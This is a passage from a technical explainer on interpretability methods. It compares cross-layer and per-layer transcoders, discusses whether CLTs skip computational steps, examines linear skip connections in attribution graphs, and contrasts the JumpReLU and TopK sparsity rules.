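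Large laboratories face a different bottleneck, which is sending data between chips. When researchers divide a transcoder's features among many chips, each chip calculates a partial prediction, and the chips then have to add these up. Ameisen and colleagues note that each chip does about the same amount of calculation for a CLT as for a PLT, but has to send more data by a factor equal to the model's number of layers. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,800 hours.

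Whether the extra compute is worthwhile depends on how well PLTs would do with the same total compute. In the 36-layer example, the compute needed for the CLT could instead train PLTs with about 320,000 features per layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some metrics and about as well on others. They explain that a CLT needs far fewer features in total to reach the same performance, which offsets the extra compute each feature requires. The comparison did not use sparse decoding, which skips the decoder vectors of inactive features and would save more compute on a CLT than on PLTs. They add that PLTs could still produce interesting results for groups that find them easier or cheaper to train.

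A CLT might not need a separate decoder vector for every feature and layer. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, learning one linear transformation between each pair of layers and sharing it among all features. Lindsey and colleagues tried a related design that they call an incremental CLT. It has only one decoder matrix per layer, which it applies to the summed activations of that layer and all earlier ones:

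$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell} \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} z^{\ell'}$$

Incremental CLTs need no more matrices than a set of PLTs, because features with the same index at different layers share a decoder vector. On GPT-2, they did about as well as PLTs with a similar number of parameters, so sharing decoders lost the benefit of writing to later layers. With a linear skip connection added, they matched ordinary CLTs, but the researchers were still investigating why.

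### Results from other groups

Lindsey and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 comes closest to a test at equal size. They gave the PLTs 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs 32,768. With GPT-2's 12 layers and 768 dimensions, this comes to about 2.4 billion parameters for the PLTs and 2.3 billion for the CLTs. They trained both on 100 million tokens and computed replacement scores for 260 prompts at different levels of sparsity.

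CLTs generally scored higher than PLTs when a few hundred features or fewer were active per token, the range researchers want for readable graphs, though the PLTs' scores were "not dramatically worse". CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B, so their advantage in Anthropic's own comparison was probably not due only to size. But the replacement score favors short paths, so the result does not establish that CLTs describe the model's computation more accurately. The comparison is also only partly independent, since several of the researchers had worked on the original Anthropic paper.

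The reason cross-layer decoders help is also unsettled. One hypothesis from Lindsey and colleagues is that part of what an MLP does is linear, and that the extra decoder vectors capture how this part carries earlier features forward. If so, a PLT with a linear skip connection should have done as well as a CLT, but it did not.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small and studied how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Dunefsky and colleagues had examined the same kind of task with a transcoder for one layer. The CLT had 589,824 features, an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%, which Goodfire considered consistent with Anthropic's results.

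The researchers built the graph from this one prompt and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year and recorded which two-digit endings each feature promoted. Several features raised the probability of later years, as expected. One of the most influential features, at layer 8, promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another contributed only when the starting year ended in 11, and promoted endings close to 11.

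Some features had no obvious connection to the task. One promoted even numbers after odd years, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of a contrast, such as "pros and cons". Another promoted small numbers after small starting years, which often worked against the correct answer. An earlier study of the model's neurons had found a cleaner pattern, in which neurons suppressed years before the starting year and promoted those after it.

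It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the CLT. Goodfire used only one prompt to select features, while the earlier study combined many, which may have filtered out less relevant parts. The researchers also had to sum each feature's decoder vectors across all layers to measure what it promotes, and they caution that this type of analysis may not carry over to CLTs. The replication shows that a CLT can recover relevant parts of a known mechanism with little manual work, but not that a PLT would have done worse, because the researchers did not train one for comparison.

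Draye and colleagues did not report a PLT baseline either. On GPT-2, their CLT had an FVU of about 0.2 with a total of 100 active features per token across all layers. On simple prompts, such as asking for the opposite of a word, its graphs had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Both scores are higher than those of Anthropic's example graph, but GPT-2 is a smaller model and the prompts were easy. The results are evidence that academic groups can train working CLTs, at least for small models.

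The least favorable comparison comes from image models. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Its vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. One additional token collects information about the whole image and determines how CLIP classifies it. The researchers replaced MLPs with either PLTs or CLTs, without error terms, and measured how often the model still chose the right label:

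| Dataset | Original model | PLTs, last 5 layers | CLT, last 5 layers | PLTs, all 12 layers | CLT, all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 51.1% |
| COCO | 43.1% | 43.0% | 43.1% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 80.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |

CLTs were slightly better when the researchers replaced only the last five layers, and slightly worse when they replaced all twelve. When they replaced the MLP outputs for the summary token alone, both types of transcoder stayed within half a percentage point of the original model's accuracy. The extra decoders therefore made little difference.

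The CLT's decoder vectors suggest one reason. Chatzoudis and colleagues calculated how much each layer's features contributed to each predicted MLP output. For image patches, most of the contribution came from the same layer, so the CLT worked much like a PLT. For the summary token, the contributions were spread over many layers. At the final layer, removing the most important source layer for each image lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%. Keeping only the four most important source layers left accuracy unchanged.

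Another reason may be that the vision transcoders were less sparse. They kept up to 128 features active per layer, or 1,536 per token over all twelve layers, compared with 88 per token in Anthropic's largest CLT for the 18-layer model. With so many active features, a PLT can represent the same information again at each layer. On GPT-2, too, CLTs had a clear advantage only with a few hundred active features or fewer. Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured only the model's accuracy and not the graphs, where a CLT could still have given shorter paths.

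## Do cross-layer transcoders leave out steps that the model takes?

A cross-layer transcoder can leave out a step of the model's computation, and the usual training loss favors this. Researchers have demonstrated it in a small network they built. The evidence from language models is less direct because nobody knows their true steps.

The graphs for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" show how a CLT could leave out a step. In the PLT graph, a group of Copenhagen features activates a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features keep activating each other. The CLT graph does not show this loop. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the loop also exists in the model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here. A CLT feature's activation is fixed at the layer where it reads, whereas each of the model's MLPs responds to whatever has reached it by that layer.

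### Amplification or a new step

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues distinguish two things that consecutive MLPs can do. They can amplify one feature together, as if they were one large MLP, or a later MLP can read what an earlier one wrote and turn it into something else, which makes the computation a sequence of steps.

When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, three MLPs in a row might respond to "Dallas" by adding a vector for Texas. A single CLT feature describes them well. If a later MLP then reads the Texas vector and adds one for Austin, the graph needs a second feature to show that step. A CLT feature that detects "Dallas" and writes both vectors would give the right answer but hide that the Austin vector depends on the Texas vector.

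Lange and colleagues suggest comparing the directions the two layers write to. If they are nearly perpendicular, the later layer is not just amplifying the earlier one's output. But this does not prove that the later layer used that output, since both could have responded to "Dallas" independently. A better test is to remove the earlier layer's contribution from the later layer's input. If the later layer still writes the same thing, its output did not depend on the earlier step.

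A model can also go through an intermediate step and take a shortcut past it at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B, along with shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. An edge that skips an intermediate step is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

### A network with known steps

To have a case with a known answer, Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand. It has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, one for each way in which a pair can differ:

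$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which checks whether both pairs differ:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

For example, if a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and i = 2 − 1 = 1, which stands for "true". If only one pair differs, e, f, g and h add up to 1 and i is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the second layer does not amplify anything that the first layer wrote.

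The researchers then trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. The PLT for the second layer read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the answer was "true", like the real neuron. The CLT had 32 features available at each layer, but used eight at the first layer and none at the second.

These eight features work as a lookup table. Four correspond to the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and each writes the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four detect a pair whose inputs are equal, and cancel what the first four would otherwise contribute. An attribution graph based on this CLT would lead from the inputs to the answer through first-layer features only. But the network can't produce the answer without its second-layer neuron, because nothing else writes to i.

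The CLT needs a table because no single feature can represent XOR. Before the activation function, a feature's value is a weighted sum of its inputs. Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature active for both (1, −1) and (−1, 1) must therefore also be active for (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so a one-step solution has to treat the cases separately. With ten pairs instead of two, a table of all the true combinations would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, while a two-step network of the same design would need only 21 neurons.

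This suggests that shortcuts should become impractical in larger problems, and Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may not be feasible there. But the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the CLT has. In the toy example, only one feature is active when the answer is "true". A CLT with millions of features can hold a large lookup table without a large penalty if few of the table's entries are active on any token.

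Real CLTs keep some intermediate steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the CLT graph contains features for the two numbers, then features for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and then features for the sum. These steps may still differ from the model's own. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure.

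### Why the penalty favors the shortcut

An active feature's penalty, λ tanh(c · ‖decoder‖ · activation), depends on the joined length of its decoder vectors. Suppose that two layers each need a vector of length 1, and that c times the activation is 1. A single feature that writes both vectors has a joined length of √2, so, leaving out λ, the penalty is

$$\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$$

Two separate features, one for each layer, cost

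$$2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$$

The same discount lets a CLT replace a chain of repeated features with one. But the length of the joined vector does not depend on whether its parts point in the same direction, so the penalty is 0.89 whether the second layer amplifies the first layer's output or computes something new from it.

The first-layer feature has to be active anyway to reconstruct the first layer's output, and its penalty is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. Adding a decoder vector for the second layer raises the penalty by only 0.13, about a sixth of what another feature would add. TopK has no such penalty and only limits the number of active features to k. A feature counts once toward that limit however many layers it writes to, so the additional vector doesn't use up any of it.

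The discount has two sources. One is that the joined length grows with the square root of the number of layers. The other is that the tanh function levels off. The table compares the current penalty with a version that adds up the lengths of the decoder vectors before applying tanh:

| c × activation | One feature, joined length | One feature, lengths added | Two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
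| 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

Adding the lengths of the decoder vectors removes the reduction in the penalty for weakly active features but hardly changes it for strongly active ones. Removing it completely would require applying tanh to each decoder vector separately. A feature that writes to seven layers would then be penalized as much as seven single-layer features, and the penalty would no longer favor merging repeated features in the CLT.

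The incentive matters only if an early feature can predict the later output, and attention limits this in a transformer. If an attention head brings new information to a token at layer 10, CLT features that read that token at layers 1 to 9 cannot respond to it. The shortcut is unusually easy in Lange and colleagues' network because it has no attention and receives all its inputs at the start.

### Evidence from language models

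If CLTs collapse later steps into early features, they should have more active features in early layers than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues trained both types on GPT-2 Small with 100 million tokens of web text. Each had about 10,000 features per layer, of which around 12 to 15 were active on average. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers. The researchers trained the PLTs jointly too, on the sum of all layers' losses, so joint training alone does not explain the difference.

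The result fits the penalty argument, but a CLT that worked as intended could also produce it. If many features first appear in early layers and later MLPs only amplify them, a CLT should represent each one once, in the layer where it first appears. We therefore can't tell from the count of active features whether the CLT is doing this or skipping steps.

CLTs do not always concentrate their features in the early layers. Zhuo and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT on a deeper model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, and found between 1.35 and 28.49 active features per layer, with the maximum at layer 16, near the middle of the model. Their TopK version, which lets layers compete for a shared budget, also peaked there, though it gave some early layers more features than their reconstruction error would suggest and the last layers very few. They attribute this to how easily features can write to later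 layers. They trained no PLTs for comparison.

In a second test, Lange and colleagues examined attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on a mixture of memorized texts, handwritten examples and random sentences from the internet. For each layer, they calculated the share of the total positive edge weight that came from features up to that layer. This share grew roughly in proportion to depth with PLTs, but with a CLT nearly all of the weight came from the first two layers.

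This comparison has several weaknesses. The CLT came from Hanna and Piotrowski and the PLTs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, so the two may differ in more than their architecture. The text gives 60 prompts, but a figure caption gives 45. The measure also assigns a feature's whole contribution to the layer where it reads. If a feature reads at the first layer and writes mostly to layer 20, its whole contribution is still counted at the first layer. Even a faithful CLT would therefore show some shift towards early layers.

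The most concrete example comes from the MIT license, where "sell" follows the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the PLT graph, this prediction comes from two groups of features in late layers. One promotes all forms of the word, such as "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they single out "sell". On this account, the model mostly uses general knowledge of language, with some memorized corrections.

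The CLT graph also contains features that promote forms of "sell" and one that is active on the commas in this particular list. But their inputs come mainly from features in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The graph suggests that the model has memorized the sentence. The researchers found no counterpart in this graph to the present-tense features.

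They tested whether these features are specific to the license. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new texts with lists of present-tense verbs, and were never active in 20 control texts. Multiplying the features' activations by −0.7 changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". In an invented license, the same change made the model favor forms such as "publishing" and "licensing".

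These tests are good evidence that the PLT features correspond to something the model uses in different contexts, though the result of 11 out of 20 suggests that their label is too broad. The tests don't show which graph better describes how the model handles the MIT license. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table there, in which case the CLT graph would be right and the intermediate structure in the PLT graph would not exist in the model. PLTs can also reproduce an MLP's output through steps that differ from the MLP's own, as an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread shows for a network that computes absolute values.

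Anthropic's perturbation tests are some evidence against a large overall difference. If the residual stream changes after a CLT feature has read it, the feature's contributions to later layers stay the same, while the model's own MLPs can respond to the change. A CLT that skipped many steps should therefore predict the effects of a perturbation poorly. In the tests on the 18-layer model, CLTs predicted the direction of these effects about as well as PLTs did. However, an average over many features could hide serious failures on particular prompts.

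### Objections

One commenter found the license example unconvincing because the CLT might just have missed a feature in this case. Lange replied that missing such features is exactly the problem, and that the loss function causes CLTs to miss them systematically. He added that the group was working on more case studies.

The two explanations have different consequences that researchers could check. If a CLT has failed to learn a feature, it should poorly reconstruct the MLP output that depends on that feature, and the graph should contain large error nodes at that point. If earlier features have absorbed the step, the reconstruction can be accurate and the error nodes small. The second case is worse for someone reading the graph, because there is no sign that a step is missing.

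Another objection, from a commenter, is that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations. The commenter suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1. For example, with a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the first layer of the hand-built network gives e = 3, so the second layer outputs 2 even though c and d are equal. There is no reason to expect a table fitted to the 16 original inputs to reproduce this.

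Lange liked the idea of the test and thought it might also work in language models. He mentioned that CLTs fail on memorized texts, where a lookup table should be enough. The group could not explain this result, which may be related. But he did not accept the definition. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would agree even on unfamiliar inputs, but an explanation of one would be wrong for the other.

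The commenter replied that he cared about faithfulness only to the extent that it affects such predictions. The disagreement is partly about what a graph is for. Tests on unusual inputs may be enough for researchers who want to predict a model's behavior, but those who want to know whether the model performed the intermediate calculations in a math problem need the graph to show the steps it actually took.

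A commenter also argued that a one-layer CLT could be faithful in the toy example, since a single MLP can compute the whole function. Lange replied that no one-layer solution is faithful to a network that uses two separate steps, however well it reconstructs the network's outputs.

### Checking a CLT graph for skipped steps

The toy network also shows what kind of perturbation test would reveal a shortcut. For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, one CLT feature writes e and h at the first layer and i at the second. Suppose a researcher removes only the feature's first-layer contribution from the original network. The CLT predicts that i will stay at 1, because the feature writes it directly. In the network, e and h are now 0, so the second-layer neuron outputs 0. The prediction is wrong because the CLT leaves out the step that computes i from e and h.

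Removing the feature's contributions at both layers would not expose the omitted step. The answer would disappear, as the CLT predicts, but the second-layer neuron could not have responded to the change in the first layer. The constrained patching that Ameisen and colleagues use has the same limitation, because it holds the MLP outputs fixed within a range of layers. A successful test over a wide range therefore provides little evidence about the steps inside that range.

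*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single CLT feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect when removed individually. The paper attributes this to redundancy.

Lange and colleagues recommend intervening on the model's own components. If removing a neuron in a middle layer disrupts the output but the CLT graph has no features at that layer, the graph has probably left something out. They also suggest comparing CLT and PLT graphs for the same prompt. This is easier, but it only shows where at least one of the graphs is wrong.

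### Proposed remedies

Lange and colleagues thought that changing the penalty was the most promising near-term remedy. They proposed adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of using the length of the concatenated vectors, but had not tried it. A commenter who had used such a penalty for CLTs on Qwen 3 models reported that the spread of active features across layers changed little, and that the lengths of the decoder vectors varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant c.

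The tanh function flattens, which may explain this result. As the table above shows, adding the lengths makes little difference once a feature is strongly active. The commenter suggested a separate term that penalizes long decoder vectors directly. The experiment was informal and measured only the spread of active features, so it doesn't show whether the graphs became more faithful.

Another option is to limit how many layers ahead a feature can write. In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT needs 3,240 decoder matrices, but it would need only around 400 if each feature could write to about five layers. Lindsey and colleagues list a limited range as an open question for reducing the resources that CLTs need. It would also rule out the longest shortcuts, but features could still skip a step within their five layers. A concept that persists through the whole model would again appear as a chain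 of features, though a shorter one than with PLTs.

Lange and colleagues also considered penalizing large differences in the number of active features between layers, but this could force a CLT to learn spurious features for layers that do very little. A more direct approach would reward features whose activations follow those of the model's own neurons at each layer, so a CLT would need more than accurate outputs to do well in training. But many neurons are polysemantic, so features that follow them closely could be hard to interpret.

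## What does a linear skip connection change?

A skip transcoder has sparse features, like an ordinary transcoder, plus a matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to the predicted output. The matrix lowers reconstruction error without increasing the number of active features. Its effect on attribution graphs is less clear, because influence can pass through the matrix without passing through any node.

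### Why part of an MLP may not need features

With x as the MLP's input and z as the feature activations, the prediction becomes

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

W_skip is a square matrix with one row and one column for each dimension of the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues credit the design to Paulo and colleagues (2025). At the start of training, W_dec and W_skip are zero and b_dec equals the average MLP output, so the transcoder predicts that average for every token. Training then fits both the features and W_skip to the remaining difference from the MLP output, but the sparsity limit applies only to the features.

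The design rests on the idea that part of what an MLP does is close to linear. Sparse features are an inefficient way to represent a linear map. Suppose that an MLP reads the value u along one direction, which can be positive or negative, and writes half of it back. Feature activations can't be negative, so a ReLU transcoder might use two features with opposite decoder vectors:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$$

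One of the two is active on every token where u is not zero. If the MLP does this for 50 independent directions, about 50 features are active on every token. A transcoder limited to 64 active features would have only about 14 left for everything else. A skip matrix can compute the same linear function without any features.

The matrix is also small. In a GPT-2 transcoder with 768 dimensions and 131,072 features per layer, it adds about 0.6 million parameters to the 201 million in the encoder and decoder, or 0.3%.

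However, some steps that a reader would want to see as features may end up in W_skip. If an MLP adds a "Texas" vector whenever the "Dallas" vector is present, a feature can represent this, but W_skip can also learn to map one direction to the other. Because the matrix has no threshold, it would also add a little "Texas" for every concept whose direction overlaps with "Dallas". A feature can avoid this interference, but training may still use the matrix because only the feature counts towards the sparsity limit.

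### Effects on reconstruction and interpretability

The original experiments used Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The transcoders used TopK with 32 to 128 active features, came in several widths, and were trained on 8 billion tokens with a plain squared-error loss. Skip transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary ones, and their features were about equally interpretable.

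The second result provides little evidence about the matrix, because automated interpretability scores are computed for each feature separately. They would not fall if part of the computation moved from readable features into an unlabelled matrix.

The largest public collection of skip transcoders is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models. It covers every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that they included skip connections because MLPs have linear behavior and because models can spread a single feature over several layers. If a later MLP only rotates or strengthens what an earlier layer wrote, W_skip can represent this, which leaves the sparse features free for new or nonlinear structure. In the Copenhagen example, a skip connection might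 replace some of the seven similar features that the PLTs learned.

McDougall and colleagues trained all their transcoders both with and without skips, so other groups can compare the two directly. They found that a skip lowered the FVU at a given L0 for both PLTs and CLTs, and they recommend the skip versions for drawing attribution graphs. In a CLT, each skip matrix connects a layer's MLP input only to the output of the same MLP. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and drawing graphs, uses a skip version for one layer of Gemma 3 4B on its page *26-GEMMASCOPE-2-TRANSCODER-262K*.

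McDougall and colleagues argue that a linear map more faithfully describes information that an MLP merely carries forward. This is true if the MLP treats the information linearly, but a good linear fit on ordinary text does not establish that. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(u), and u is between 2 and 5 on almost all text. A skip can reproduce the neuron exactly on such text. If a researcher reverses an earlier feature and drives u to −4, the neuron outputs 0, while the skip predicts −4. Perturbation tests often make changes of this size, so they could expose the difference.

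### The extra term in an edge

In an ordinary PLT graph, the edge between two features on the same token is the source's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector d_s and the target's encoder vector e_t. A skip adds another linear route. The source's contribution to the residual stream is part of the input to every later MLP, and each skip matrix adds a transformed copy of it. With one layer between source and target, the edge becomes

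$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \left( e_t \cdot d_s + e_t \cdot W_{skip}\,d_s \right)$$

Suppose the source has an activation of 4, and the dot product is 0.2 for the direct route and 0.3 for the route through the skip. The direct route contributes 0.8 and the skip contributes 1.2. The graph shows a single edge with a weight of 2, even though 60% of that weight comes from the MLP in between, which has no node on this path.

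With more layers in between, the source's contribution can pass through any combination of skips:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, e_t^{\top} \left(I + W_{skip}^{\ell_t - 1}\right) \cdots \left(I + W_{skip}^{\ell_s + 1}\right) d_s$$

The identity matrix I represents the route past an MLP. As before, the formula leaves out attention and the fixed normalization factors. Each layer doubles the number of routes, so an edge with 24 layers between its two ends combines more than 16 million routes. A backward pass sums them without listing each one.

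The normalization factors matter more here than in an ordinary PLT graph. The direct route is scaled only at the target, but a route through a skip is also scaled at each MLP it crosses. These factors change from prompt to prompt, so the relative weight of the direct and skip routes does too. The connection between two features is therefore no longer a fixed number multiplied by one normalization factor.

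Lindsey and colleagues call the result an "effective CLT". The skips transform a feature's decoder vector, so the feature acts as if it had additional decoder vectors at later layers. In GPT-2, twelve skip matrices have about 7 million parameters, while a CLT with 32,768 features per layer needs about 1.7 billion for its additional decoder vectors. The skips are more limited, however, because each matrix transforms the contributions of all features in the same way, while a CLT can learn separate later outputs for each feature.

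A linear skip connection reads the residual stream at its own layer, so it responds to changes that come too late to affect a CLT feature. If a researcher removes the "Texas" vector before that layer, the skip's contribution changes, as the MLP's would. This avoids one cause of the unfaithful shortcuts in CLTs, though an edge in the graph can still contain a hidden step.

Circuit-tracing software has to allow for this route explicitly. The library by Hanna and colleagues calculates edges with a backward pass that blocks gradients at earlier MLP outputs. For a skip transcoder, the pass has to let gradients through the skip term, or the term's whole contribution would have to count as error. The library's documentation lists PLTs for Gemma 3 as supported and names features, errors and tokens as the sources of edges. It describes no separate type of node for a skip and does not specify how edges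 treat one. To measure how much of an edge passes through skips, a reader could calculate the edge with the skip matrices and again with them set to zero.

### How lower error can leave less explained

The input to a skip contains everything earlier layers wrote, including the parts their transcoders failed to reconstruct, so the skip transforms these errors along with the features. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the entire skip term can lower a transcoder's reconstruction loss, but only the part that comes from earlier features can raise the replacement score. The rest counts as influence from earlier error nodes.

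For example, suppose that a target gets all its input from one MLP's output. The features of that MLP receive 90% of their input from the prompt's tokens and 10% from earlier errors. The input that passes through the skip is 60% tokens and 40% errors. In this simplified case, no contributions cancel out:

| Share of the target's input | Without skip | With skip |
|---|---|---|
| From this layer's features | 80% | 50% |
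| Through the skip | – | 40% |
| From this layer's error | 20% | 10% |
| Traced back to tokens | 72% | 69% |

Without the skip, the share of influence traced back to tokens is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. With the skip, it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 69%. The skip halves the layer's own error, but a larger share of the total influence comes from errors.

Whether the skip raises or lowers the score depends on how much error it passes on. If only 10% of its input came from errors, the share traced to tokens would rise to 81%. In this example, the skip lowers the score once errors make up about a third of its input. A skip plausibly passes on more error than features do, because its matrix can transmit many directions at once, while a feature reads a single direction and is unaffected by anything that does not overlap with it.

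### Comparisons of graphs with and without skips

On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but generally slightly worse replacement scores. They suspect that the skips transfer errors from earlier layers, so those errors have a larger effect on later computation. The worse scores are more striking because a skip can bypass features and shorten paths, which would normally raise the replacement score.

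The exception was very high sparsity, where skip versions did better. This fits the feature-budget argument. When very few features can be active, using them to represent a linear map takes up a larger share of the budget, so moving the map into a matrix should help most.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the skip connection helped overall. Skip transcoders again had lower replacement scores than ordinary ones at the same reconstruction error, but their error at a given L0 was low enough to make up for this. The effect of a skip connection therefore differs between models and cannot be predicted from a lower FVU alone.

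McDougall and colleagues compared graphs by counting the feature nodes needed to account for a given share of the total influence. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model has to complete an acronym. Graphs with skip connections needed fewer nodes than graphs without them, for both PLTs and CLTs.

This is evidence that skips can make a graph more compact, but it comes from one prompt and does not separate influence that starts at tokens from influence that starts at errors. A skip can also reduce the number of nodes by moving part of the computation into the edges. That makes the graph easier to read if the missing nodes only repeated an earlier feature, but it hides a step of the computation if they represented a distinct one.

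Neither group tested the skip graphs by perturbing the original model, so it is still unknown whether a skip connection makes the steps in a graph more faithful or less faithful to those the model takes.

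## Which sparsity rule works better, JumpReLU or TopK?

Neither rule works better in every comparison. TopK lets researchers set the number of active features exactly, and in a detailed test on cross-layer transcoders it gave lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU. However, the JumpReLU transcoder in that test lost many of its features during training, and JumpReLU did about as well as TopK or better in several other experiments. The attribution graphs differed less than the reconstruction errors did.

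### JumpReLU

The encoder of a transcoder first computes a number u for each feature, called its pre-activation. JumpReLU keeps this number if it exceeds the feature's threshold θ, and otherwise sets it to zero:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU for sparse autoencoders and explains why a threshold helps. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is about 5 when its concept is present and between −1 and 1 when it is absent. With a plain ReLU, the feature is slightly active on many irrelevant tokens. Subtracting 1 from every pre-activation would stop this, but it would also lower the 5 to 4, so the feature would contribute too little when its concept is present. A threshold of 1 sets the small activations to zero and leaves the 5 unchanged.

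The L1 penalty of the original transcoder also makes activations too small. Suppose a feature's activation a should be 5. If the loss is (5 − a)² + λa with λ = 1, it is lowest at a = 4.5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by penalizing the number of active features, regardless of how large their activations are.

This makes the threshold hard to train. The loss changes in jumps as a feature switches on or off, and between the jumps its gradient with respect to θ is zero. But the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly, because a small increase in θ switches the feature off on a small share of them. The gradient of this average is

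$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta} = (R - \lambda)\,p(\theta)$$

Here p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and R is how much the squared error would grow if the feature were off on tokens at its threshold. If R is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, keeping the feature active on those tokens lowers the loss, so training lowers the threshold. If λ is 0.5 instead, training raises the threshold.

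To estimate this gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which replaces the true derivative with an artificial one during the backward pass. The artificial derivative is nonzero only if the pre-activation is within a window around θ. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy because few tokens fall inside it, while a wide window biases the estimate by including tokens far from the threshold.

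Researchers have combined JumpReLU with several sparsity penalties. A penalty on the number of active features affects only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder are trained only to minimize reconstruction error. Anthropic's tanh penalty is smooth, so it also affects the encoder and decoder. It hardly shrinks strong activations, because tanh is almost flat for large values.

With both penalties, researchers have to use trial and error to find the λ that gives the L0 they want. The right λ can also change with the size of the transcoder. When Ameisen and colleagues trained larger CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, L0 rose unless they increased λ.

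A quadratic penalty includes a target T for the number of active features:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{T}\,(L_0 - T)^2$$

One more active feature then adds about 4λ(L0 − T)/T to the penalty. With a λ of 5 and a target T of 360, the increase is 20 when 720 features are active, about 5 when 452 are active, and zero at the target. Training can therefore stall above the target, at the point where switching off another feature would reduce the penalty by less than it would increase the error.

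### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK keeps the k strongest features on each token, so it needs no sparsity penalty or thresholds. The encoder and decoder train only to reduce error, though researchers usually add a small auxiliary loss to help features that have stopped firing.

TopK allows every token the same number of active features, k, however complex the token is. Suppose one token needs 20 features, another needs 4, and k is 12. TopK discards 8 useful features on the first token and may activate 8 unnecessary ones on the second. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposes BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k strongest activations across a batch of n tokens, so these two tokens could have 20 and 4 active features.

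*Priors in Time* (2025) compares the rules as sparsity penalties. TopK, which limits each token to k features, is equivalent to a penalty with a different coefficient for every token. BatchTopK uses one coefficient for the whole batch, so the error reduction required to add a feature is the same for every token. JumpReLU with a fixed λ works similarly.

On GPT-2, a BatchTopK autoencoder activated a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active features were start-of-text tokens, which carry little information.

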